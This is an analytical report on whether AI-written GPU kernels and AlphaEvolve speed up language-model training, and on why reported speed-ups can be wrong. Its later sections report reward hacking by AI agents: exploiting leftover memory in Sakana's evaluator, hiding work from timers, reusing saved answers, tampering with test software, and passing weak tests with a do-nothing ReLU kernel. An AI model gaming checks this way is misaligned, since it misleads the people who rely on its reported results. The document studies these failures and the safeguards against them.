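*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, gives three figures for algorithmic progress, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. Their agreement means less than it seems to, because one is an estimate of how fast the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance is falling, another comes from the falling prices of open models, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

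The factor of ten is also open to some doubt. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' algorithms are. His main explanation is that much of the gain came from better training data. Another is that some methods help more in larger models, so companies got part of the gain by training larger ones.

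If Ho is right about data, the conversion compares AlphaEvolve's kernel with a lot of work unrelated to code. That's a fair way to measure how much the kernel sped up AI progress, but it would be a harsh way to judge AlphaEvolve's skill at kernel engineering.

Training compute is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that it has increased roughly fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that is a factor of 15 a year, so a 1% saving equals only 1.4 days of progress.

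We can treat the 0.7% of computing resources that Google recovered with its new scheduling function in the same way, but compare it with the growth in AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* (2026) estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 0.7% more capacity equals about 2.1 days of growth. Growth seems to have slowed since. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at 2.6-fold over a year, which would make the 0.7% worth 2.7 days. Most of the recovered capacity is probably in ordinary servers rather than AI chips, so both figures overstate the value of the scheduling result.

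A single saving of 1% puts Google about three days ahead but doesn't change the pace of progress. At the threefold rate, Google would need about 11 extra savings of this size every year to raise the pace by 10%. That's almost one a month, which may be possible because each search takes only days. It would be harder to find 11 new places each year where a search can still take 1% off the entire training run.

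### Why a company would still want it

A one per cent cut in training time saves a lot of money when training is very expensive. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of known size was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the run used H100s at half that speed, it would have taken about 280 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips working for a year. A one per cent cut would save the equivalent of 320 chips working for a year.

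The dollar value depends on what a chip-hour costs. If an H100 costs $25,000, the price Epoch AI uses, and lasts four years, the chips for such a run cost about $200 million, and a 1% saving is worth about $2 million. This is a rough estimate, not a published cost, and it leaves out electricity, buildings and networks. Newer runs may be much larger, but Cunningham and colleagues note that there has been little data on their size since 2024.

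The saving also recurs in every run that uses the kernel, and Google has many chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. One per cent of those shipments is 20,000 H100s. Google's real saving must be smaller, because many TPUs do work other than training Gemini.

The value of the faster kernel depends on whether it also speeds up experiments, because most of the computing power in AI research goes to experiments rather than to the final run that produces a finished model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If Google's split is similar and only the final run got 1% faster, that would free 0.1% of its research compute. AlphaEvolve's rule should save more than that, because it works for matrices of many shapes and researchers can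 use it in their experiments too. It doesn't reduce salaries, which made up about a third of the cost of training a model in another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Savings in different parts of the work also multiply. If a new training recipe needs half as many operations and a new kernel does each operation in 1% less time, the run takes 49.5% of its old time. The kernel still saves 1% after the recipe improves, as long as it takes up the same share of the run. Ten successive savings of 1% shorten a run by 9.6%, and 50 shorten it by 39%.

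Google could also keep the training time the same and use the saving to train a slightly better model. Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to estimate the improvement. They compare the computing power used to train each model with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of computing power, so 1% more computing power adds about 0.065 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. By this measure, it would take about 15 gains like AlphaEvolve's to add one point.

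The slope describes an average over many models, and nobody could detect a difference of 0.065 points in practice. But the slope suggests that this link in the feedback loop is weak, because a model that improves by a fifteenth of the gain from a minor release will hardly be better at finding the next kernel improvement.

### The ceiling set by the chip

How much kernel engineers can still save on a given chip depends on the share of its theoretical speed that training runs already reach.

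Wongpanich and colleagues report 72% for a large language model, one of the better published figures. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, raising that run to 100% would equal 3.6 months of ordinary progress, and raising a run from 50% to 100% would equal 7.6 months. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the same improvements would equal 1.7 and 3.6 months.

These are upper limits on what AlphaEvolve, its successors and human engineers could together still gain by making the same operations run faster on the same chips. The practical limits are lower, since a run also has to move data between chips and do work that doesn't suit the fastest arithmetic units. But the 72% comes from a fairly small run of 1,024 chips. Keeping many times that number busy is harder, so the largest runs may well have more room for improvement.

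Cunningham and colleagues include such ceilings in their model of the feedback loop, and the ceilings can end a burst of rapid progress. Improvements to training recipes have no known comparable limit. Algorithmic efficiency that tripled every year for ten years would rise by a factor of 59,000, while a kernel that starts at half the chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

Each new generation of chips creates new opportunities to improve kernels, but much of this tuning only brings the new chip to the same fraction of its theoretical speed as the old chip had already reached. The total gain from kernels over several generations is therefore much smaller than the sum of the announced gains.

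## How well do AI systems write the kernels that models run on?

AlphaEvolve changed only the rule for dividing up matrices in one of Gemini's kernels. Other systems write whole kernels, and one that did so reliably would let companies tune far more kernels than their specialists have time for.

These systems all follow much the same procedure. An engineer supplies a reference program in PyTorch, which defines the operation without chip-specific details. A language model writes a kernel that should give the same output. A compiler turns the kernel into machine code or reports an error. If the kernel compiles, a test program runs it and the reference on the same random inputs and compares the outputs, with some tolerance for rounding. If the outputs match, it times both. The model then gets the error messages or the timings and tries again.

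Ouyang, Guo and colleagues turned this procedure into *KernelBench* (2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete models. The main baseline is PyTorch's "eager" mode, which runs operations one at a time, each with its own ready-made kernel. For a single matrix multiplication, that kernel usually comes from NVIDIA's specialists and is hard to beat.

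A sequence of operations is easier to speed up. In eager mode, each operation writes its result to the chip's large memory, and the next one reads it back. A single kernel that does all the steps can keep the intermediate results in the small, fast memory. This is called fusion, and it saves time even if the arithmetic gets no faster.

In February 2025, the best models wrote kernels that were both correct and faster than the baseline on fewer than 20% of KernelBench's tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, beat eager PyTorch on 12% of the tasks with a single operation, 36% of those with a sequence of operations and 2% of those with a complete model. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that a lack of example code held the models back. CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, makes up only 0.073% of a popular collection of public code.

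### Trying again

The simplest way to get a better kernel is to have the model write many and keep the best. When DeepSeek-V3 had 100 attempts at each sequence instead of one, the share on which it beat PyTorch rose from 4% to 37%. But more attempts don't help much if the model has almost no chance of success on any of them. DeepSeek-V3 never wrote a correct kernel for any of a group of 34 convolutions (operations common in image models), even in 100 attempts.

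Feedback helps more. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, letting the model see its errors and timings and revise its kernel several times raised the 12% for single operations to 43% and the 36% for sequences to 72%. NVIDIA's engineers described similar work with DeepSeek-R1 on the company's blog the same month. They called it "inference-time scaling", which means giving a model more computing time to answer. This approach works with any model and needs no training.

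### Training a model on kernels

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making behaviour that scored well more likely. Kernels suit this method because their correctness and speed can be scored automatically.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 180 KernelBench tasks. A wrong kernel scored 0. A correct one scored

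0.3 + baseline time / kernel time

so a correct kernel that took half the baseline's time scored 2.3, and one that took twice the baseline's time scored 0.8.

When the model got only one attempt per task, its scores stopped rising after about 50 training steps. Many of its kernels were one small fix away from working but still scored 0, so training taught the model not to write them. It also had little reason to risk an ambitious design. Baronio and colleagues then let it revise its kernel over four turns and gave each kernel some credit for the ones that came after it. The next kernel's score counted at 40%, the one after that at 16%, and so on. If three successive kernels scored 0, 0.8 and 2.3, the first one earned

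0 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 2.3 ≈ 0.69

although it was wrong, because it led to something good.

They tested the result, called Kevin, on 100 tasks it had not seen in training. For each task, Kevin made 16 separate series of eight kernels, and the fastest correct one counted. It found a correct kernel for 82% of the tasks, up from 56% before training. Its mean speed-up, with failures counted as 0, rose from 0.53 to 1.10. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 0.78 under the same conditions. The version trained on single attempts solved as many tasks as Kevin but had a mean speed-up of 0.85, so learning to revise seems to have made the kernels faster rather than more often correct.

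The mean speed-up over PyTorch was 1.10, but a few large wins pulled it up. Even the best of 128 kernels beat PyTorch on only 43% of the tasks. In a typical single series of eight, the mean speed-up was 0.40, which is slower than PyTorch.

According to *Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026), CUDA-L1 gives the model several earlier versions of a kernel with their measured speeds, so that it can work out why some are faster. Its successor, CUDA-L2, applies reinforcement learning to matrix multiplication kernels in particular.

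Reinforcement learning needs a reasonably capable model to start from. Baronio and colleagues also tried a model with 7 billion parameters, but it failed to learn the task and found ways to cheat on the test instead. A specialized model also has to compete with general ones that improve every few months. Qu and colleagues note that most of the strong recent results on new hardware come from groups that left the model unchanged and built a better search around it.

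### Searching with an archive

An evolutionary or tree search keeps many earlier kernels and can return to any of them, while repeated prompting usually continues from the latest attempt. Kernel-Smith, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the chip company MetaX, combines an evolutionary search with a model trained for that search. The search uses OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

This kind of search needs very steady timing. If a slow kernel is mistakenly measured as fast, the search keeps it and builds on it in later rounds. Du and colleagues therefore timed every kernel repeatedly and discarded outliers, which reduced the variation to within 1%.

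To train the model, the researchers collected 59,000 pieces of PyTorch code from GitHub and had other AI models write kernels for it and improve them step by step. Training worked best on the steps that had brought the largest gains. Training on every step worked badly because prompts from late in a search contained the kernels that the model was supposed to discover at earlier steps, and it memorized them. Training on only the first step, the translation from PyTorch, was too easy.

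Extra training made Kernel-Smith better at some kernels and worse at others than Claude Opus 4.6, a leading general model from the same period. On KernelBench, Kernel-Smith reached a mean speed-up of 3.70 after 40 rounds of search, counting kernels slower than PyTorch as 0. In the same search, Claude reached 3.33 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 2.83. Kernel-Smith's lead comes mostly from sequences of operations, where it scored 7.77 to Claude's 5.83. On complete models, Claude scored 2.02 to Kernel-Smith's 1.02. Claude also wrote correct kernels more often and beat PyTorch on 77% of tasks, compared with 70% for Kernel-Smith.

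These averages use eager PyTorch as the baseline, so fusion raises them considerably. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) concludes that current models rarely beat PyTorch on operations limited by arithmetic, although they can beat eager mode where fusion saves memory traffic. Qu and colleagues report that its stricter tests cut the best model's speed-up from 1.43× to 0.88×.

### Meta's kernels in production

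In *KernelEvolve*, Meta uses a tree search in which each node is a kernel and each branch is a revision. The system can revise the fastest kernel so far or work on less explored branches. A kernel that fails its tests scores 0. In one 300-step search, the final kernel ran about 3.4 times as fast as the early drafts.

The system uses general models to write its kernels, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Meta's own models. The outside models could not have learned much about MTIA, Meta's accelerator, from public code, so the system keeps a library of notes on each chip and adds the relevant ones to the prompt.

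Meta tested the system on 160 basic PyTorch operators, such as addition and cosine, for three chips: NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI350 and the MTIA v3. All 480 combinations of operator and chip passed the correctness test. That is good coverage, but it doesn't show that the kernels are fast. Meta plots the search's progress for six of the operators. Among these, the cosine kernel became about three times as fast as PyTorch, two others stayed close to PyTorch's speed, and the addition kernel reached only 70% of it.

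Coverage matters to Meta because, if a chip lacks a kernel for even one operator, the company may have to run part of the model on separate CPU servers and send data back and forth. In one case, this raised the minimum response time among the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

Meta reports speed-ups of 1.25 to 17 times over PyTorch for individual kernels from real workloads, not for whole models. Most of these kernels belong to its recommendation and advertising models. A few come from its Llama language model, but Meta lists those under inference.

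One of them, a convolution that reads through a user's past activity, shows where the time goes. PyTorch's version launches five kernels. In Meta's trace, the convolution itself takes only 26% of the time, and most of the rest goes on rearranging data into the layout that NVIDIA's kernel expects and then back again. The AI-written version works on the data as it is. Its convolution kernel takes about twice as long as NVIDIA's, but the whole operation takes 43% less time, because the rearranging is gone. (The tracing adds some time of its own, so these shares are approximate.)

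Engineers already knew a trick that avoids some of the rearranging. Compared with a version that uses it, the new kernel was 1.62 times as fast on an H100 in the number format used for serving, and 1.30 times as fast in the one used for training. The same search produced a speed-up of only 6% on AMD's MI350, but 4.71 times on MTIA. Meta attributes the difference to NVIDIA's more mature software. There was much more room for improvement on MTIA, where people had done less tuning.

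The convolution kernel is also narrowly specialized. On one much larger input, which the search had not targeted, it ran at about half the speed of the baseline. Meta therefore keeps the standard kernels available and uses the new one only where it's faster. This is safe, but a reported speed-up may apply only to the input shapes a company happens to use.

### Measuring against the hardware limit

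A speed-up of 4.71 times may come from a fast kernel or a slow baseline. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, addresses this problem by comparing kernels with what the chip could do in theory. It has 235 problems for the B200 chip. The researchers had a language model extract 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 AI models, then chose a varied set from these. Forty-six of the problems come from the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust each parameter.

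The hardware limit follows the rule of thumb from the tiling example: the arithmetic time or the data-moving time, whichever is longer, assuming ideal fusion. NVIDIA calls this the "speed of light", hence SOL. Let tb be the baseline's time, tsol the hardware limit and tk the kernel's time. The score is

(tb − tsol) / ((tk − tsol) + (tb − tsol))

Suppose the baseline takes 10 milliseconds, the limit is 2, and a new kernel takes 4. The score is 8 / (2 + 8), or 0.8. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the limit scores 1, and one that takes 20 milliseconds scores 0.31. An incorrect kernel scores 0.

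The same kernel has a speed-up of 2.5, but that figure does not measure how much time is left to save. In NVIDIA's tests of AI-written programs, the speed-up over the PyTorch reference had almost no correlation with how far the program still was from the chip's limit. A program could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time the chip needed.

The calculated limit accounts for the shapes of the inputs but not their values, so a kernel that exploits repeated values could in principle beat it. A kernel running on a chip that slows down to save power might never reach it.

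The baseline is also unusual because NVIDIA had AI agents optimize the reference programs over several rounds, using only PyTorch and standard Python packages, and kept the fastest valid result for each problem. This baseline is harder to beat than plain PyTorch, but it isn't the best a human specialist could write in CUDA, so beating it doesn't prove that an AI system is better than the specialists. NVIDIA keeps the baseline programs secret and may replace them with faster ones, which would lower everyone's scores.

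### Amazon's search with a thousand agents

In November 2026, Amazon's CompoundingKernel held first place on the three public SOL-ExecBench boards it had entered. Qu and colleagues describe it as four nested loops, with Claude Opus 5.5 in every AI role:

1. A "child" agent gets an existing kernel and one idea to try. It edits, compiles and times the kernel, and software outside the model checks the result. Correct kernels go into an archive.
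2. A controller, also a language model, reads the archive, picks the next kernel to work on or asks for a completely new design, and writes the next idea.
3. Other agents watch the whole operation and fix faults in the test software and tools.
4. People decide which kernels to submit to the public boards, and when.

The archive lets the search build on kernels that are slower than its current best. On one problem, which combined attention with several matrix multiplications, the search had reached a speed-up of 9.71. The controller then requested a different attention kernel that used special features of the B200, and the first attempt reached only 1.52. The next agent found the fault and raised the speed-up to 7.10. A third agent put the new attention into the best kernel so far, which raised that kernel's speed-up from 12.93 to 13.97, and later work took it to 27.36. A search that kept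 only improvements would have discarded the new design. On about a third of the problems, the final kernel descends from one that was at least 10% slower than the best at the time.

The finished kernels average 4.40 times the speed of NVIDIA's baseline over 209 problems, as timed on NVIDIA's site, and all of them passed the site's correctness tests. The median is 3.78 times, so a few outliers don't explain the high average. However, 21 kernels were less than 1.5 times as fast as the baseline, including two that were slower than it.

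Amazon's results look good but still fall short of the hardware limit. On the single operations, the average speed-up is 4.04, very roughly 40% of the tenfold speed-up that a perfect kernel would bring. On the low-precision problems, it is 9.19, very roughly 24% of a possible 38-fold speed-up. Plain matrix multiplications and complete layers are among the furthest from the limit.

People had no part in choosing which kernel to revise or what to try, but they built the early system and approved each submission and any fixes to the test software. From late October, they also moved agents to the problems on which Amazon was just behind first place, and added notes to some of the prompts, including suggestions about design. The kernels are still impressive, but the first places resulted partly from human decisions about where to direct effort.

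Qu and colleagues call the system "self-improving", which is true in the sense that each kernel in the archive can help the model write the next. But each problem started from an empty archive, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed the same throughout, so the run did not make the model itself better at writing kernels.

Their experiments suggest that testing speed limits the search more than the quality of the ideas does. They compared the AI controller with an ordinary tree-search program that picked kernels by a formula. In 24 hours, the controller did better on 35 of 38 problems, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. With equal numbers of attempts, it did better on only 15. Requiring the agents to read expert notes on kernel design made no measurable difference. At one point, agents were queuing for GPUs that were only 13% busy, because each agent reserved a GPU while its code was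 still compiling. Moving compilation elsewhere, along with other fixes, raised the number of kernels tested per hour by a factor of 3.6. These comparisons used earlier versions of the system or single runs, so they're suggestive rather than conclusive.

Testing more kernels brings diminishing gains, however. The first 2% of candidate kernels produced 81% of the total gain, measured from the first correct kernel on each problem. On each board, 73–85% of the total rise in average score came in the first 15% of the running time.

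This is partly because each successive halving of a kernel's running time adds less to NVIDIA's score. If a perfect kernel takes a tenth of the baseline's time, the first halving adds 0.19, the second 0.16 and the third 0.12. But that decline is much too gradual to explain why 98% of the candidates contributed only 19% of the gain. Late improvements decided many of the contest's rankings, so a hundredth of the effort might not have been enough to win, but a company that only wanted cheaper computing could have stopped much sooner.

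The results of the four systems are hard to compare because they use different baselines and averages.

| Described by | System | Approach | Baseline | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues | Kevin | Reinforcement learning, then revision | Eager PyTorch | 1.10 on average, failures count as 0 |
| Du and colleagues | Kernel-Smith | Trained model in an evolutionary search | Eager PyTorch | 3.70 on average, slower kernels count as 0 |
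| *KernelEvolve* | KernelEvolve | General models in a tree search | PyTorch, in several versions | 1.25 to 17 in production cases |
| Qu and colleagues | CompoundingKernel | General model with an archive and a controller | PyTorch programs optimized by AI | 4.40 on average |

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of system. On Amazon's machines, the CompoundingKernel kernels ran 11.2 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler. The corresponding speed-up over NVIDIA's baseline was 4.47 times, and most of the difference came from the weaker baseline.

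### From a faster kernel to a faster model

The best evidence of how AI-written kernels affect language models comes from inference. Kernel-Smith wrote kernels that were accepted into SGLang and LMDeploy, two widely used programs for serving language models. The programs' developers measured the whole system before and after the kernels were added.

The SGLang kernel prepares bookkeeping data for attention. In isolation it ran 4.78 times as fast as the old code, but it typically cut a Llama model's response time by only about 0.5%, so by Amdahl's law the old code must have taken up less than 1% of that time. In one of the 24 settings tested, the model became slightly slower. The LMDeploy kernel, which chooses which parts of a DeepSeek model should handle each token, was only 1.36 times as fast as the old code. But it sped up the model several times as much as the SGLang kernel did, raising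 throughput by 1.85–3.00%, because that step took up roughly 7–11% of the time.

Amazon has not yet made this kind of measurement. Qu and colleagues plan to put their kernels into a serving program and expect a smaller gain than 4.40, because such programs already use well-tuned kernels.

Training a large language model would probably dilute the gains in a similar way. AI systems have done best at fusing small operations and at using new or neglected chips, but most of the arithmetic in a large training run is matrix multiplication, which specialists have tuned for years. Fusing operations still helps because it reduces the time a chip spends moving data, which leaves more time for multiplying. New chips also give AI systems a chance to tune matrix multiplication before specialists do.

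None of these four projects reports that its kernels are used to train a large language model. Meta's comes closest, with kernels for training recommendation models. Its largest speed-up, the factor of 17, is for a backward pass on MTIA. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training, but it didn't write the kernel itself. AI companies rarely publish the kernels they train with, so some may already be using AI-written ones.

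## How can a reported speed-up be wrong?

A speed-up compares the running times of two programs that are supposed to do the same work. It is misleading if the new program skips some of that work, or if the old one was needlessly slow. Both have happened with AI-written kernels. Automatic search makes such errors more likely, because it tries thousands of programs and keeps whichever scores highest, even if the high score comes from one of these errors.

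### Kernels that skip the work

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to translate PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and then an evolutionary search to make the kernels faster. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch, according to the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

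Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm these gains. On 20 February, one of them wrote on X that the system had achieved its hundredfold speed-up by hacking the evaluation script. Qu and colleagues, who cite the post, attribute the result to reused memory. A kernel could do nothing and still pass, because the reference program's correct answer was still in memory and the evaluator checked it as if it were the kernel's output.

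Within days, Sakana admitted that the search had found this fault and other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company credited the readers who had tested its kernels, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and apologized, in a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that in preliminary results the real gain was closer to "10% to 100%", or a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times. Techmeme's summary of that interview, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, describes the original claim as a hundredfold speed-up of training, which would be a much bigger claim than a hundredfold speed-up of some kernels.

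In September, Sakana's researchers published better numbers in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their improved system had an average speed-up of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with exploitable faults. Some of the fake speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times, and a few that large can greatly raise an average. If 97 kernels have a real speed-up of 1.5 and three have a fake one of 60, the average is about 3.3.

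Sakana's problem also occurred at NVIDIA, where Lin and colleagues had AI agents optimize the programs in SOL-ExecBench. Their checks flagged 589 of the agents' submissions (14.5%) for reward hacking. Some hid work from the timer, some reused a saved answer, and some tampered with the test software or calculated at a lower precision than the task allowed. These are only the submissions the checks caught, and nobody knows how many others got through.

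It can also be hard to say what counts as cheating. On one of Amazon's problems, the kernels timed several variants of themselves on their first run and then used the fastest. Engineers often tune programs this way, but Qu and colleagues came to treat it as a reward hack and banned it. An agent replaced the timing runs with a fixed table of choices, which cut the speed-up only from 25.36 to 23.88, so most of the speed-up here was real. The search soon made up the loss.

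### Kernels that are right only on the tests

A kernel can also do some real work but give wrong results on inputs that the evaluator never tries. In an extreme example from *KernelBench-Verified*, researchers at Meta and Stanford asked GPT-5.5 for a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. The standard test inputs contained no negative numbers, so a kernel that returned its input unchanged passed the test, with a reported 374-fold speed-up.

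A stricter evaluator also tests each kernel on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. This reduced GPT-5.5's average speed-up on single operations from 1.37× to 1.17×.

Ordinary mistakes can also make a reported speed-up wrong. One of Amazon's kernels saved time by calculating with 16-bit numbers, which can't go above 65,504 in the format it used. It gave correct answers for every matrix shape but overflowed on stress inputs, which contain deliberately extreme values. Qu and colleagues dropped it, and the speed-up on that problem fell from 1.62 to about 0.48, meaning that the best remaining kernel took about twice as long as the baseline.

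A corrected kernel can still become faster, though. On another problem, the fastest early kernel had a speed-up of 5.73, but its rounding errors grew with the size of the matrices, and it failed on some sizes outside the official test. Fixing this reduced the speed-up to 4.17. Further search starting from the corrected kernel eventually raised it to 15.20.

Speed can also depend on the test inputs, as it did with Meta's convolution kernel. Lange and colleagues timed their kernels on input shapes that they had not used in the search. Kernels for two simple operations lost much of their speed advantage, while one for a block of an image model kept it.

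### A slow baseline

Amazon's kernels were 11.2 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler and 4.47 times as fast as NVIDIA's baseline. Qu and colleagues attribute a factor of 2.11 in this difference to the compiler being a weaker baseline, and a factor of 1.19 to Amazon's chips running at a higher clock speed than NVIDIA's. The weaker baseline probably explains more than that, because Amazon seems to have timed both its kernels and the compiler's output on its own chips, so the faster clock should have helped both.

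Clock speed matters more when the two times come from different machines. Qu and colleagues got an average speed-up of 5.30 when they divided NVIDIA's published baseline times by the times from their own chips. With NVIDIA's timings for most of the kernels, the same code had an average speed-up of 4.47.

A single setting can also make a baseline much too slow. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have special units for matrix multiplication, and PyTorch has a setting that uses them for 32-bit numbers at slightly reduced precision. This makes some multiplications up to eight times as fast. KernelBench's standard baseline leaves the setting off, so an AI-written kernel can appear much faster just by turning it on. *KernelBench-Verified* turns it on for PyTorch too. On sequences of operations, this change alone cut GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter correctness tests then lowered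 it only to 0.85.

However, GPT-5.5 can beat PyTorch. In a 16-bit format, for which PyTorch uses the fast units by default, GPT-5.5's kernels for the same kind of task reached a speed-up of 1.63. The model also had only five independent attempts at each problem and no feedback, so the results may understate what it can do.

The most useful baseline is whatever program the company would otherwise run. Google used this kind of baseline for both of AlphaEvolve's main results. (Baselines are also central to the dispute over AlphaChip, Google's system for laying out chips.)

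### Gains that don't carry over

A search can overfit to its test even without exploiting flaws in it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) studied four open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve. It rescored programs that had improved on the public tests of programming contests, this time using private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another system's lost 1,610 despite doing better on the public ones. The comparison covers only 30 pairs of runs and problems, none of which involves kernels, but searches for faster kernels work in much the same way.

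Random variation in timing causes a milder form of this problem. Suppose a thousand kernels are equally fast and each measurement is typically off by 1%. The kernel with the best measurement will then look about 3% faster than it is. Timing that kernel again removes most of this bias. AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up is far too large to be noise of this size, but many of the small improvements late in a long search could be.

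A real speed-up in one kernel can also make little difference to the whole system. The SGLang kernel that was 4.78 times as fast as the old code cut a model's response time by only about 0.5%. Higher memory use can offset a speed-up too. In *KernelBench-Verified*, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels raised peak memory use. A training run with little memory to spare may have to process smaller batches to fit such a kernel, which could slow training by more than the kernel speeds it up.

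### What the checks can prove

Correctness by construction, as in AlphaEvolve's search for block sizes, is very strong evidence that a program gives the right answer. It works only if engineers restrict what the AI system can change, and it doesn't show that the result is faster.

Random tests are good at finding common errors, but if a kernel fails on one input in a thousand, 100 random tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time. Stress inputs help because the engineer picks values that are likely to cause failures, but they only cover the kinds of failure the engineer thought of. Held-out shapes show whether a gain extends beyond the cases used in the search, as long as nobody repeatedly uses them to choose between candidates.

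The program that checks a kernel should run outside the model's control. NVIDIA's evaluator changes the inputs between runs, checks whether anything has altered the timing functions, and flags any kernel that appears to run faster than the hardware allows. But an evaluator can also have bugs. For a while, Amazon's counted some kernels as correct although it had tested them on only part of the required inputs. Thorough checks also take a lot of computing time. Qu and colleagues ran their extra robustness check on only 2.6% of candidates, though these included about 95% of the candidates that set a new record on their problem.

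Language models can review code with little effort, but they miss errors. In tests with small sets of kernels, the reviewers that Lange and colleagues developed were right about 82% of the time on compilation errors and 73% on numerical errors. They are more useful as a filter before the real test than as a replacement for it. For *KernelBench-Verified*, two models reviewed the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the stricter tests. Both models flagged the same six as suspicious, and the researchers confirmed that four of these were reward hacks, so the stricter tests had missed at least that many.

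A proof can cover every possible input, which testing can't. Google's experts confirmed that AlphaEvolve's FlashAttention code is correct for all inputs, but such checking is slow. Amazon's kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, and its system writes them much faster than people can read them. Qu and colleagues looked for software that could prove the kernels correct, but the best tool covered only about 16% of the problems, because such tools don't yet model some of the B200's newer operations.

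Only measurement after deployment can show what a company gained from an optimization. It needs a careful comparison, since workloads and other software change at the same time. A correctness test is still necessary, because a subtly wrong kernel could make training faster and the model slightly worse.

### How well the main claims have held up

The table puts the main claims roughly in order, from the best supported to the worst.

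| Claim | Who checked it | What the check covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-Smith's kernels sped up two serving programs by about 0.5% and 1.85–3% | The programs' developers | The whole system, before and after | Inference only |
| Amazon's kernels are 4.40 times as fast as the baseline | NVIDIA's benchmark site | Correctness and speed of each kernel | No whole-system test |
| AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources | Google | All its data centres, after the rollout | No raw data or margin of error |
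| AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% | Google | Kernel speed on real TPUs, with held-out shapes | No account of how Google got the 1% |
| AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention by 32% | Google | Random inputs and expert review | One configuration, no reported deployment |
| Klarna doubled a model's training speed | Klarna | Not described | No baseline, in an advertisement |
| The AI CUDA Engineer's kernels are 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch | Outside users | Sakana's published kernels | Refuted |

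Nobody outside Google appears to have checked the 1% or 0.7% figures. Google sells AlphaEvolve, so it has a reason to present the system favourably.

The 0.7% figure is still quite credible because measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results. Anyone can test the published scoring function in a simulator, but only Google can measure how much capacity it recovers in Google's data centres.

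The 1% saving in Gemini's training time is less certain, because Google DeepMind doesn't say whether it measured the saving or calculated it from the kernel's share of the running time. A calculation could miss time lost to waiting for other chips. But the most common errors in this field are unlikely here, because AlphaEvolve couldn't change what the kernel calculates and the baseline was the experts' own rule. An outsider could check the figure by running the same stretch of Gemini's training with the old rule and the new one and comparing the time per step, but Google would have to provide the code and the chips.

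## Does AI-assisted chip design feed back into training?

Faster kernels can only bring a chip closer to its theoretical speed, so raising that limit requires a better chip. Google has used AI for two parts of its TPU design. AlphaChip, a system from 2020, decides where a chip's large components go on its surface, and AlphaEvolve has edited arithmetic circuits. AlphaChip has also caused one of the longest disputes in the field, mainly over whether it beats the methods engineers already had.

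### How AlphaChip arranges a chip

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a computing core or a memory controller. A netlist lists each block's components and the connections between them. Up to a few hundred of the components are macros, which are large parts, mostly memories. The rest are standard cells, tiny logic gates that can number in the millions. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go.

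A good placement puts connected components close together, because long wires delay signals and use more power. But packing components too tightly may leave too little room for the wires. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, the *Nature* paper on AlphaChip, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) write that there are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to put 1,000 clusters of components on a grid of 1,000 cells, far too many to try. They also write that engineers needed months to produce a layout, partly because the design software could take up to 72 hours to evaluate each attempt.

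AlphaChip treats the task as a game in which each move places one macro:

1. A neural network receives the netlist, the positions of the macros placed so far, and the next macro. It gives a probability to each cell of a grid laid over the block, leaving out cells where the macro isn't allowed.
2. The system picks a cell, places the macro there and moves on to the next one.
3. Once all the macros are in place, a conventional program arranges clusters of standard cells around them.
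4. The system scores the finished layout and uses the score to train the network by reinforcement learning.

The score, or reward, is

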